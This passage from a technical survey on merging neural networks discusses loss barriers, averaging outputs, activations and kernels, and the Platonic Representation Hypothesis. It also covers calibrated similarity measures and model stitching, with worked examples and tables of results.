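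|W_A P z_B|² + |W_B Pᵀ z_A|²

The two terms measure the length of the vector produced by applying each network's weights to the other's activations. Reordering the next layer's neurons does not change these lengths, so each layer is a separate problem, unlike in weight matching. Each problem is still NP-hard, so the method approximates a solution by allowing weighted averages of orderings, improving the average step by step, and then choosing a single ordering close to the result. One version uses activations from 1% of the training images, while the other uses only the weights and treats ReLU as the identity function.

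The table shows test accuracy, averaged over three pairs of networks.

| Network and dataset | Width | Parents | Plain average | Weight matching | New method, weights only | New method, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 1× | 97.58% | 93.42% | 97.58% | 96.66% | 97.09% |
| Simple network, Fashion-MNIST | 1× | 87.87% | 72.51% | 82.90% | 85.45% | 85.11% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1× | 86.72% | 60.92% | 80.42% | 87.12% | 86.98% |
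| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 91.88% | 82.84% | 85.32% | 89.54% | 92.00% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 2× | 65.59% | 37.88% | 54.18% | 65.04% | 64.56% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 32× | 74.49% | 61.43% | 61.38% | 70.18% | 73.21% |

The VGG-11 result on CIFAR-10 is the most striking because the average matched its parents at the networks' standard width. This shows that the extreme widths of the earlier experiments are not always necessary, although ResNet-20 still needed a lot of extra width. Weight matching remained the best method for MNIST. All the parents were trained with the same strong weight decay of 0.003, so the method may work less well on networks trained differently.

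Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai also measured the loss across the triangle whose corners are network A, the reordered network B, and the sum of their weights, θA + π(θB). After calibration, the loss was low throughout the triangle. LEWC explains why the sum works. Adding the weights instead of averaging them leaves out the factor of ½, so under the same conditions each layer outputs the full sum of its parents' activations, and the activations don't shrink. But when two networks are similar, adding their weights roughly doubles every layer's effect.

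### Two routes to a low barrier

A low loss barrier can therefore arise in two ways. In the first, the networks' neurons correspond, and each network's weights act on the other's activations much as they do on its own. Zhou and colleagues showed that the early layers of one such network can even feed directly into the later layers of the other. This happens with copies of a partly trained network and with independently trained networks after successful weight matching. In the second, the two computations run side by side in different parts of the same network, and their results are combined only at the end.

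The second route does not require similar representations. In the |x| example, suppose B's third neuron has an input weight of 2 and an output weight of ½. B still computes |x|, and the average of A and B still outputs ½|x|. But for the inputs 3 and −3, the diagonal entries of B's kernel are now 36 and 9, while A's are both 9. This difference in how the networks relate the inputs has no effect on the merged result. Similarly, one image classifier could recognise cats by their ears and another by their fur, and the average would work as long as neither interfered with the other. The interference-reducing method can even merge some networks trained on different datasets by adding their weights.

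LMC alone is therefore not evidence that two networks share representations or that they differ. Before the change to B's third neuron, A and B had identical kernels and still did not interfere. Ito and colleagues compared the wide networks' activations one neuron at a time, which cannot distinguish different representations from the same representation with its neurons reordered. Telling these apart requires a comparison that does not depend on neuron order, such as comparing the networks' kernels.

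## What would a shared basin in representation space mean?

Defining a loss basin requires a space whose points are models, a path between two of them, and a loss to measure along the path. All three are clear in weight space. Wang and colleagues suggest that separately trained models may lie "in the same loss basin with respect to their representations", but that description doesn't specify the path or the loss.

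In *On Defining Neural Averaging*, Lee and Ngo (2026) ask what it means to average neural networks and answer in terms of weights. For representations, one can average two networks' outputs, activations or kernels. Each choice gives a different definition of a shared basin, and under some definitions, any two networks share a basin, even if they are untrained.

### Averaging outputs

Suppose each point in the space is a full set of predictions, one for every input. The straight line between networks A and B then consists of weighted averages of their predictions, and its midpoint is their ensemble.

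The usual losses, such as squared error and cross-entropy, are convex functions of the prediction. This means that the loss of an average is never greater than the average of the losses, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. For predictions p_A and p_B,

L(λp_A + (1 − λ)p_B) ≤ λL(p_A) + (1 − λ)L(p_B)

The loss barrier is measured against the interpolation on the right-hand side, so it is always zero. The inequality holds for each input separately, and therefore for any dataset, including test data.

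An ensemble that averages two networks' probabilities can have a lower loss than either network and still be less accurate. Suppose there are two classes and two photographs. Network A gives the right class a probability of 0.6 on the first photograph and 0.1 on the second, and network B gives it 0.1 on the first and 0.6 on the second. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the right class's probability, so each network has an average loss of (0.51 + 2.30)/2 = 1.41. The ensemble gives the right class a probability of 0.35 on both photographs, which lowers the loss to 1.05. But the ensemble misclassifies both photographs, while each network classifies one correctly.

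Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, found a milder version of this in a network they trained to tell melanomas from benign skin growths. They averaged the predictions of many variants of the network, each with some neurons randomly switched off. As they added variants, cross-entropy fell steadily, but accuracy showed no clear trend. Accuracy rose on images that a very large ensemble would classify correctly and fell on the others. They also proved that if the loss is convex and there is no reason to expect one model to do better than another, adding a model never raises the ensemble's expected loss.

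Under this definition, all networks for a given task share a basin. This follows from the loss function alone, so we learn nothing about the networks from it. The guarantee is also weak, since the ensemble can still do worse than the better of its two members.

### Averaging activations

The last hidden layer of a classifier produces activations h(x) for an input x, and a readout matrix W turns these into scores, Wh(x). If two networks have the same width, we can average their activations neuron by neuron.

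This can fail even when the networks are equivalent. Suppose h_B = −h_A and W_B = −W_A. The two minus signs cancel, so A and B give the same scores for every input. But their average activations are zero for every input, and no readout can then tell a cat from a lorry. (Activations cannot be negative just after ReLU, but they can be in a transformer's residual stream, for example. After ReLU, a different order of neurons causes similar trouble.)

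The activations therefore need aligning first. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, point out that the raw distance between two networks' activations is usually meaningless, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Let X and Y be tables of the two networks' activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each column's mean. The Procrustes distance is

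min over Q of |X − YQ|

where Q can be any rotation or reflection. In the example above, Q reverses every sign and the distance is zero. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) builds spaces in which all the aligned versions of a representation count as one point. The strictest kind of alignment it considers matches neurons one to one.

A loss also requires a readout. Suppose that, after alignment, both networks use the same weights W. Because the readout is linear,

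W(λh_A + (1 − λ)h_B) = λWh_A + (1 − λ)Wh_B

Averaging the activations now gives the same result as averaging the outputs, so there is again no barrier. However, the parents' losses here are computed with the shared readout and may be high. If we skip the alignment in the example and give both networks A's readout, the barrier is zero, but B's scores all have the wrong sign. A shared basin should connect two good models, so one readout must work well for both.

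How demanding this is depends on which alignments we allow. If any invertible map V will do, a perfect one almost always exists. We need W_A V = W_B, so that A's readout gives B's scores when applied to B's aligned activations:

W_A(Vh_B) = W_B h_B

Such a V exists whenever the two layers have the same width and each readout's rows, one for each class, are linearly independent. The claim is then true by algebra, whatever the networks have learned. If we allow only rotations and reflections, an exact match requires W_A W_Aᵀ = W_B W_Bᵀ, meaning the class vectors in the two readouts must have the same lengths and the same angles between them. Two separate training runs are not guaranteed to meet this condition.

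The guarantee does not hold in earlier layers because the rest of the network is not linear. For example, suppose both networks share all their later layers, which map an activation h to |h|, and the correct output is 1. Activations of 1 in A and −1 in B both give the correct output, but their average is 0, which gives 0. Whether averaging works in the middle of a network therefore has to be tested experimentally.

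### Averaging kernels

Kernels remove the need for alignment. The kernel of the activations X is K = XXᵀ, and rotating the activations by Q gives

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

so the kernel stays the same. In the example with reversed signs, A and B have identical kernels, and their average is the same kernel again.

The same holds for reordering neurons. Crisostomi notes that putting networks into the shared neuron order used by C²M³ therefore leaves their CKA scores unchanged. Two networks can be the same point in kernel space even when a high barrier separates them in weight space.

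The reverse can also happen, as when rescaling a neuron in the |x| network changed its kernel but not its function. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, studied how the kernel can vary in this way in a linear autoencoder, a simple network that learns to compress its inputs and reconstruct them. Under an idealised form of gradient descent, two runs with different random starts almost never reached the same kernel, even up to scale. More training data did not remove the difference, but weight decay did.

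In one sense, kernels and aligned activations contain the same information. Harvey and colleagues proved that the Procrustes distance between two sets of activations equals a distance between their centred kernels, the Bures distance, which comes from the study of optimal transport and quantum states. But a straight line between kernels is not the same path as a straight line between activations. Suppose each network has one neuron, and there are two inputs. A's neuron responds with 1 to the first input and 0 to the second, and B's does the opposite. Averaging the activations gives ½ for both inputs, which makes them indistinguishable. The kernels are

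K_A = diag(1, 0) and K_B = diag(0, 1)

where diag lists the diagonal entries of a table whose other entries are zero. Their average is diag(½, ½), which still separates the two inputs.

The reason is that averaging kernels amounts to keeping both sets of features. If we join the two networks' activations end to end and divide them all by √2, the dot product for inputs x and x′ is

½ h_A(x) · h_A(x′) + ½ h_B(x) · h_B(x′)

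which is the average of the two kernel entries. For the cat and the dog in the earlier example, the joined vectors are (3, 0, 1, 2, 2)/√2 and (6, 3, 4, 5, 2)/√2, and their dot product is (18 + 18)/2 = 18.

This is a standard fact in multiple kernel learning, which combines several kernels into one. Dwaraknath, Ergen and Pilanci (2023), in *Fixing the NTK*, state it for any weighted average, where each model's features are multiplied by the square root of its weight. Lanckriet, Cristianini and colleagues (2004), in *Learning the Kernel Matrix with Semidefinite Programming*, describe it as embedding the data in "disjoint feature spaces" and weighting them. The weights matter because a network with activations ten times as large has kernel entries a hundred times as large and would dominate an unweighted average. Kernels therefore need to be on a common scale before they are compared or combined.

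### Why kernels have no training barrier

A kernel makes no predictions of its own, so it has no loss until we add a readout. A natural choice is the best linear readout that the kernel allows. Let y be the list of correct answers for the training inputs. Ridge regression chooses readout weights w to minimise

|y − Xw|² + μ|w|²

where the second term, with μ above zero, penalises large weights. The solution is w = Xᵀa, with a = (K + μI)⁻¹y, where I is the identity matrix. The remaining errors are y − Ka = μa, and the squared length of w is aᵀKa. The minimum is therefore

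J(K) = μ²aᵀa + μaᵀKa = μaᵀ(K + μI)a = μyᵀ(K + μI)⁻¹y

This depends on the activations only through the kernel, so it gives every kernel a definite training loss.

J is also convex in K. To see this, write it as a maximum over all possible lists a:

J(K) = μ × max over a of { 2aᵀy − aᵀ(K + μI)a }

If we fix a, the expression in brackets changes at a constant rate as K moves along a straight line. Its value at the midpoint between K_A and K_B is therefore the mean of its values at the two ends. Neither of those values can exceed the maximum at its own end, and this is true for every a, including the best one for the midpoint. So

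J(½K_A + ½K_B) ≤ ½J(K_A) + ½J(K_B)

and the same argument works for any other point on the line.

Lanckriet and colleagues used this argument in 2004 for support vector machines, classifiers that maximize the gap between two classes. *Stochastic Low-Rank Kernel Learning for Regression* (2012) relies on the same property for ridge regression, and *Low-rank matrix factorization with attributes* extends it to any convex loss.

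For the two one-neuron networks, let both correct answers be 1 and let μ = 1. Then K_A + I = diag(2, 1), so J(K_A) = 1/2 + 1/1 = 1.5, and J(K_B) is also 1.5. For the average kernel, (K_A + K_B)/2 + I = diag(1.5, 1.5), so the loss is 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33. Averaging lowers the loss because each network responds to an input that the other does not respond to.

The joined features explain why there can never be a barrier. If w_A and w_B are the best readouts for the two networks, then giving the joined features the readout weights w_A/√2 and w_B/√2 averages both the networks' predictions and their penalties. By Jensen's inequality, the total is at most the average of the parents' losses. In the example, this gives 1.375. Training a new readout on the joined features can only lower the total, here to 1.33. The average kernel's training loss is therefore no higher than that of an ensemble of the two readouts.

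There would be no barrier even if K_A and K_B came from two untrained networks, or from a language model and a table of random features. So finding no barrier in this sense is not evidence that training leads networks to a common basin.

The average can also be worse than the better parent. Suppose K_A = diag(1, 1), while B's neurons never respond, so K_B is all zeros. With the same y and μ, the parents' losses are 1 and 2. The average kernel's loss is 1.33, which is below the parents' mean of 1.5 but above A's loss of 1.

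### Why averages look more like other models

We can also judge an average kernel by its similarity to the kernel of a third model, such as a more accurate one. Averaging tends to raise this similarity too, for purely geometric reasons.

CKA, the similarity score used earlier, treats each kernel as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between two such lists. The activations are first centred, so that each neuron's mean is zero. If we also scale each kernel to length 1, CKA is simply the dot product of the two lists. Let a and b be the CKA of K_A and K_B with a third kernel T, and let c be their CKA with each other. The average kernel's dot product with T is (a + b)/2, and its squared length is

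¼(1 + 1 + 2c) = (1 + c)/2

Dividing the dot product by the length gives

CKA(average, T) = (a + b)/2 × √(2/(1 + c))

Since c is at most 1, the square root is at least 1, so the average's similarity to T is at least the mean of the parents' similarities to T. If both parents have a CKA of 0.6 with T and 0.5 with each other, the average has a CKA of 0.6 × 1.155 = 0.69 with T, higher than either parent. If the parents' CKAs with T are 0.9 and 0.3 instead, the average's is still 0.69, well below the better parent's.

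The boost depends only on how similar the parents are to each other. With c = 0.5, the average kernel's similarity to T is about 15% above the parents' mean for every possible T, whether T comes from an excellent model, an untrained one or a table recording which inputs share a class. Wang and colleagues report that the average kernel moves towards that of a more accurate model and that the similarity landscape around the teachers' kernels is convex. With CKA as the measure, we should expect some movement of this kind from any kernels. We should also expect a landscape without separate peaks, because all the kernels within a given angle of T form a cone, and a straight line between two points in the cone stays inside it. It would be more telling if the average were closer to the accurate model than either parent is, and if that gain were larger than its gain in similarity to models no better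 than the parents.

A higher CKA is also limited evidence that two representations agree on any particular task. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts from two representations agree, averaged over random sets of target answers. Most of these sets don't resemble a real task, so two representations could agree well on average and still differ on the distinction a task depends on, such as cat or dog.

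### Claims that need experiments

The most important open question is whether an average kernel performs better on new data than the kernels it averages. The convexity result covers only the loss on the training inputs. Lanckriet and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a kernel that covers both training and test inputs. The training loss does not depend on the test entries, so a kernel whose test entries are all zero could have the lowest possible training loss and still be useless for prediction. Averaging existing kernels rules out such extreme cases, but it does not guarantee better predictions.

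Their experiments show that the two are only loosely connected. They combined three standard kernels, all on the same scale, with non-negative weights chosen to minimise a support vector machine's training objective. They then measured accuracy on held-out examples.

| Dataset | Best objective, single kernel | Objective, combination | Best test accuracy, single kernel | Test accuracy, combination |
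|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 33.5 | 21.4 | 84.3% | 84.6% |
| Sonar | 23.3 | 23.3 | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Breast cancer | 44.9 | 33.7 | 96.4% | 94.4% |
| Ionosphere | 23.2 | 18.3 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Artificial data | 22.3 | 10.6 | 95.7% | 96.6% |

The combination had a lower training objective than any single kernel on four of the five datasets, but it was clearly more accurate only on the artificial data. On breast cancer it was less accurate than the best single kernel, even though that kernel's objective was far worse (77.0, against 33.7 for the combination). On heart disease, the single kernel with the best objective had a test accuracy of only 59.5%.

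Combining kernels worked better when they contained different information. For news articles, Lanckriet and colleagues combined a kernel based on word counts with one based on 500 automatically extracted concepts. The combination was more accurate than either kernel alone on four of five topics. These were hand-designed kernels with tuned weights, so the results are weak evidence of how much neural networks would gain from plain averaging. But they suggest that the gain depends on whether each parent network has information the other lacks.

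Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) is the average fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. It has no guarantee like the one for CKA. In the invented example below, k is 2, and the table gives the squared distances from one photograph to six others. Squared distances are sums and differences of kernel entries, so averaging two kernels also averages their squared distances.

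| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Photo 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Model B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the nearest neighbours in a third, more accurate model are photos 1 and 2. Model A's are photos 1 and 3, and model B's are photos 2 and 4, so each has a 50% overlap with the third model. The average kernel's nearest neighbours are photos 5 and 6, so its overlap with the third model is zero.

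A good CKA score does not guarantee high neighbour overlap, because the two measures respond to different things. Shi and colleagues point out that stretching all distances by an increasing function leaves every neighbour set unchanged but can lower CKA, in some cases almost to zero. If averaging real networks' kernels does raise their neighbour overlap with better models, that is a finding about the networks, since mathematics alone does not ensure it.

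It is also an open question whether a single network of the original size can produce the average kernel. Interpolating between two networks' weights always gives a network of that size, though perhaps a bad one. Every point on the line between their kernels has a reasonable training loss, but it may not correspond to a network of that size. The two one-neuron networks are an example. Their average kernel, diag(½, ½), represents the two inputs as perpendicular vectors of equal length, which takes two neurons because a single neuron would put both vectors on the same line. Similarly, the average kernel of two 512-neuron layers can need up to 1,024 neurons.

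The joined features produce this kernel exactly, but computing them for a new input means running both networks, as in an ensemble. *From Charts to Atlas* (2023) reports a similar limit in its own method, which merges the representation spaces of several models. The merged space can serve as a starting point for training other models, but it is not itself a trained model. Getting a single network requires training a student to match the average kernel, as Wang and colleagues do, and then testing whether the match holds on unseen inputs.

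How hard it is for a student of the original width to match the average of its parents' kernels depends on how much the parents' representations overlap. If the kernels are identical, their average needs no extra neurons, but averaging them gains nothing. If they have nothing in common, the student cannot reproduce everything in both. Averaging is most promising when the networks share most of their structure and differ mainly in their errors.

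## How alike are the representations of separately trained networks?

Separately trained networks often represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. The match is closest when the networks share an architecture and a kind of training data, and much weaker when one was trained on images and the other on text. Most of the published debate is about image and text models, because of a 2024 hypothesis that even their representations are converging.

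### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained with different goals and on different kinds of data are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and captions are like those shadows, and models trained on either should learn to represent the same underlying world. Two of these researchers, Cheung and Isola, also worked on the later proposal to merge models by averaging kernels.

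Part of the case is mathematical. A contrastive model learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations that do not. Huh and colleagues showed that, under idealised conditions, the dot product between its representations of x and x′ becomes

h(x) · h(x′) = log [P(x, x′) / (P(x)P(x′))] + constant

Here P(x, x′) is the probability that x and x′ occur together, and P(x)P(x′) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. If red and orange occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is log 4 ≈ 1.39. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, pictures occur together with the same probabilities as their captions, so an image model and a language model have the same kernel, apart from a constant. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover real captions, which omit much of what a picture shows (the word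 "apple" does not specify its colour).

To test the hypothesis, they first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 other image tasks had more similar representations. Sixty of the 78 were ResNets trained on various collections of images, many of them synthetic, so the weaker models may have differed partly because they were trained on different images.

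They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, and counted how many items appeared in both lists. They repeated this for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the mKNN reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Random lists would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences. They preferred mKNN because CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind.

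### Correcting for chance

Similarity scores can rise with model size even when two representations have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace this to the width and depth of the models. If we shuffle one model's inputs, so that the photographs no longer match the captions, CKA does not fall to zero. For n inputs, its average is

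√(p_A p_B) / (n − 1)

where p_A and p_B are the effective numbers of dimensions in which the two models' activations vary. With 1,024 inputs and effective dimensions of 100 and 400, this is 200/1,023 ≈ 0.20. Wider models usually have more effective dimensions, so they get higher scores by chance. The corresponding figure for mKNN is k/(n − 1), about 0.01 for ten neighbours, however wide the models are. Depth matters because a deeper model has more layers to compare, which makes it more likely that the best pair of layers scores well by luck.

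Their remedy, calibration, measures how far a score exceeds what chance produces:

1. Compute the score s for the true pairing, including the choice of the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle one model's inputs and compute the score again in the same way. Repeat this a few hundred times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

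A score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if τ is 0.1, but only 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for mKNN it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

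Shi and colleagues dispute that the global trend disappears. When the score being calibrated is a maximum over pairs of layers, the pair with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, even if a different pair has the best true score. Suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.40 and its highest chance level is 0.10, while a larger model's figures are 0.50 and 0.30. Calibration turns 0.40 into 0.33 and 0.50 into 0.29, so the larger model looks less aligned. But its best score may come from layers where the chance level is no higher than in the small model.

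They tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between a model's size and its highest CKA with a vision model, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where CKA grew faster than the highest chance level, but not in the other families. When Shi and colleagues chose a middle or final layer in advance, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

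The evidence on either side is thin. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so their trends could be due to chance. The results also depend on how the activations are prepared. Huh and colleagues cap extreme values before scaling every vector to the same length. Without the cap, the trends in BLOOMZ's middle layers reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN. So although the neighbour trend remains after calibration, it is less secure than that result suggests.

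### Closer neighbours in larger collections

Among 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. A larger collection contains closer matches, so the nearest neighbours in two models can differ in finer details. For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be another car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption about a car of the same make and model in any pose.

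*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model. The overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 images to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed strongly in large collections (0.35 to 0.62 on a neighbour measure). The overlap between images and text held steady only when the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the collection's size. An overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance in a collection that large, but identical representations would agree at every scale. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

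They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the original trend. These models kept improving on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but their agreement with vision models levelled off. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to poor captions. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, and correlated the overlap with scores on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. The correlation was 0.26 and 0.46 on two collections with short, noisy captions, and 0.66 on one with careful human descriptions. It was still 0.59 after they shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. The overlap did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics test, which depends less on knowledge of the visible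 world.

With careful descriptions, the overlap between separately trained vision and language models rose above 0.3, higher than the overlap between CLIP's image and text halves, which were trained to match images with text. Most of the agreement on the Wikipedia images lay in about 100 dimensions, while the language models use thousands.

Koepke and colleagues tested machine-written ImageNet captions of up to 500 words and found that agreement between vision and language models stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. CKA between vision and language models reached 83–92% of its value between vision models, but the rank correlation between the two models' distances, over all pairs of images, reached only 51–58%. This suggests that the agreement is coarse, because CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which the inputs vary most. Their results within single ImageNet classes fit that account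 less well. Differences between images are finest there, yet the rank correlation rose to 77–85% of its value between vision models.

Similarity scores also capture fine detail poorly. In *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025), they separated matching image–text pairs from clearly unrelated ones, but not from pairs that differed only in small attributes.

### Shared neighbours and shared distances

CKA differs from mKNN in covering all pairs of inputs instead of only close ones, and in comparing numerical similarities instead of the identities of neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) varied these two properties separately. Its global counterpart to mKNN was the number of links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, each tree being the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. After calibration, this overlap rose with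 capability much as mKNN did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across 204 image–text pairs. The paper concludes that models agree on global structure as well as on local neighbourhoods.

A correlation that high suggests that both scores may measure the same thing. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so the overlap between trees mostly measures what mKNN measures with k = 1.

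You and colleagues then required the distances to agree too. They gave each shared neighbour a weight of

exp(−|log(d_A/d_B)| / t)

where d_A and d_B are its distances in the two models, on a common scale, and t sets the tolerance. With t = 0.1, 39% of the calibrated mKNN remained, and with t = 0.01, only 6%. The overlap between spanning trees shrank slightly more, and the trend with capability flattened in both. They conclude that models share structure more than geometry.

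This is a strict test, however. A 10% difference in distance gives a weight of 0.39 at t = 0.1, but less than 0.0001 at t = 0.01. The 39% is therefore about what we would expect if distances to shared neighbours typically differed by 10%, which is not a large disagreement.

Shi and colleagues attribute much of the dispute to differences in how strict each measure is. If two models agree on all distances, they also rank the distances in the same order, and if they agree on that order, every input has the same neighbours in both, but the reverse does not hold. The theory of Huh and colleagues implies agreement on all distances, whereas their evidence concerns agreement on neighbours, which is much weaker.

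Vision and language models differ in how they order distances, not just in how they space them. Shi and colleagues compared 136 pairs and found that, after a simple rescaling and shift, the best increasing function typically explained only about 0.1% of the discrepancy or less.

### Networks of the same kind

Model merging usually involves networks that take the same kind of input, and their representations are much more alike than those of networks that take different kinds. On the Wikipedia images, Herbst and colleagues found a highest overlap of 0.54 between two vision models and about 0.5 between two language models, compared with 0.14 between a vision model and a language model.

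Those pairs still differed in design or training. Shi and colleagues also compared language models of the same design, Pythia-410M, trained from different random seeds. They measured the overlap with ten neighbours on collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs and calculated how quickly it fell as the collections grew. If the overlap is proportional to n^s for n inputs, a slope s of 0 means it does not fall. The last column below follows from the median slopes.

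| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Median slope | Overlap left after 64-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, different seeds | 4 | −0.01 | 96% |
| Two vision models | 10 | −0.21 | 42% |
| Vision and language | 15 | −0.57 | 9% |
| Unrelated models | – | −1.00 | 2% |

The Pythia models kept almost all their overlap, so any agreement between them extended to close neighbours. This result is the most relevant to merging networks of one design, although it comes from four pairs of one small model. Networks with different random starts do not always reach such agreement. Neyshabur and colleagues' chest X-ray networks had a CKA of only 0.009 in their first block of layers.

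Whether two runs agree on distances can depend on the training method. In the linear autoencoders of Shi and colleagues, for example, weight decay removed the differences between runs. The reason can be seen in a version with one neuron, which multiplies its input by E to get the activation and then by W to reconstruct the input. The reconstruction is perfect whenever EW = 1. One solution is E = 1 and W = 1. Another is E = 2 and W = ½, which doubles every activation. Without weight decay, gradient descent in very small steps keeps E² − W² at its starting value, so the solution it reaches depends on the random starting weights. Weight decay favours solutions with a smaller E² + W², which is 2 for the first solution and 4.25 for the second. With several neurons and no weight decay, two runs may stretch different features, so their kernels differ in shape as well as size.

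Shi and colleagues compared pairs of training runs of larger linear autoencoders by neighbours, distances and CKA. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs agreed within a preset tolerance on any of these measures at any finite sample size. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples upwards. Starting from very small weights had the same effect.

Non-linear networks seem less sensitive. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on 250,000 pictures and compared the nine-neuron layer just before the output. All 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, though Shi and colleagues had predicted otherwise. With weight decay, all 96 also agreed on distances.

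The training objective also affects how alike the representations are. For a simplified model, Shi and colleagues proved that two different contrastive losses give the distances between inputs the same order but different spacing. With enough data, mKNN would reach 1 while CKA stayed below 1. Their simulations confirmed this, but it took around 17 billion training examples for the order of all distances among eight inputs to match. The result did not hold for image networks trained on 500,000 pictures. In all 64 pairs trained with the two losses, the networks differed even in which inputs were neighbours, and adjusting the spacing removed only about 15% of the discrepancy that remained after a rescaling and shift. In practice, changing the objective probably changes more than the spacing of distances.

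### Can one network use another's representations?

Model stitching tests agreement by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Let h_A(x) be the first network's activations at some layer, and let g_B stand for the rest of the second network. The stitched network computes

g_B(S h_A(x) + c)

where S is a matrix and c is a list of constants. One freezes both networks and trains only S and c. If the result is accurate, the second network can use the first one's representations after a linear map.

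Stitching separately trained networks together often works. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), who stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of places, and the result still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) found that networks trained without labels were closely compatible with networks trained with them.

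Stitching is a weaker condition than matching kernels, because the linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others. It could therefore undo the differences between the autoencoders above, even though their kernels differ. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error after stitching in terms of how well the kernels align. This supports inferring successful stitching from similar kernels, but not the reverse.

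A trained stitching layer can even create agreement that was not there. Suppose network A recognises aeroplanes by the blue sky behind them, and network B recognises them by their wings. If every aeroplane in the training pictures has a blue sky, the stitching layer can learn to turn A's signal for sky into B's signal for wings. The stitched network is then accurate on such pictures, although A may not represent wings at all. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) showed, according to Koepke and colleagues, that networks can be functionally compatible even when their internal representations do not match.

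*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also concludes that training a stitching layer only on final outputs can overstate how similar two networks are. Matching the activations directly can understate it, because this penalises differences that later layers ignore. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the stitching layer so that the stitched network also reproduces B's activations in the layers after the join.

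Moschella and colleagues (2022) avoided training a stitching layer by representing each input as its similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. In the earlier example, let the cat and the lorry be the anchors. In both models, the dog has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the cat and 0.45 with the lorry. Its relative representation is therefore (0.89, 0.45) in both, even though one model has two neurons and the other has three. A decoder trained on relative representations from one encoder can then use those from another. Huh and colleagues report that an encoder trained in English worked with a decoder trained in another language, such as French.

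Relative representations are essentially rows of a normalised kernel, so their success is direct evidence that kernels can carry usable information between networks. However, both networks must process the same anchors, or translations of them.

Jha and colleagues (2025) developed vec2vec, a method that translates between the vectors different models assign to passages of text, without information about which vectors belong to the same passage. As Koepke and colleagues note, it relies on cycle consistency, which means that translating a vector into the other model's space and back should return the original. Any reversible map satisfies this condition, so the translated vectors also need to be distributed like the other model's own.

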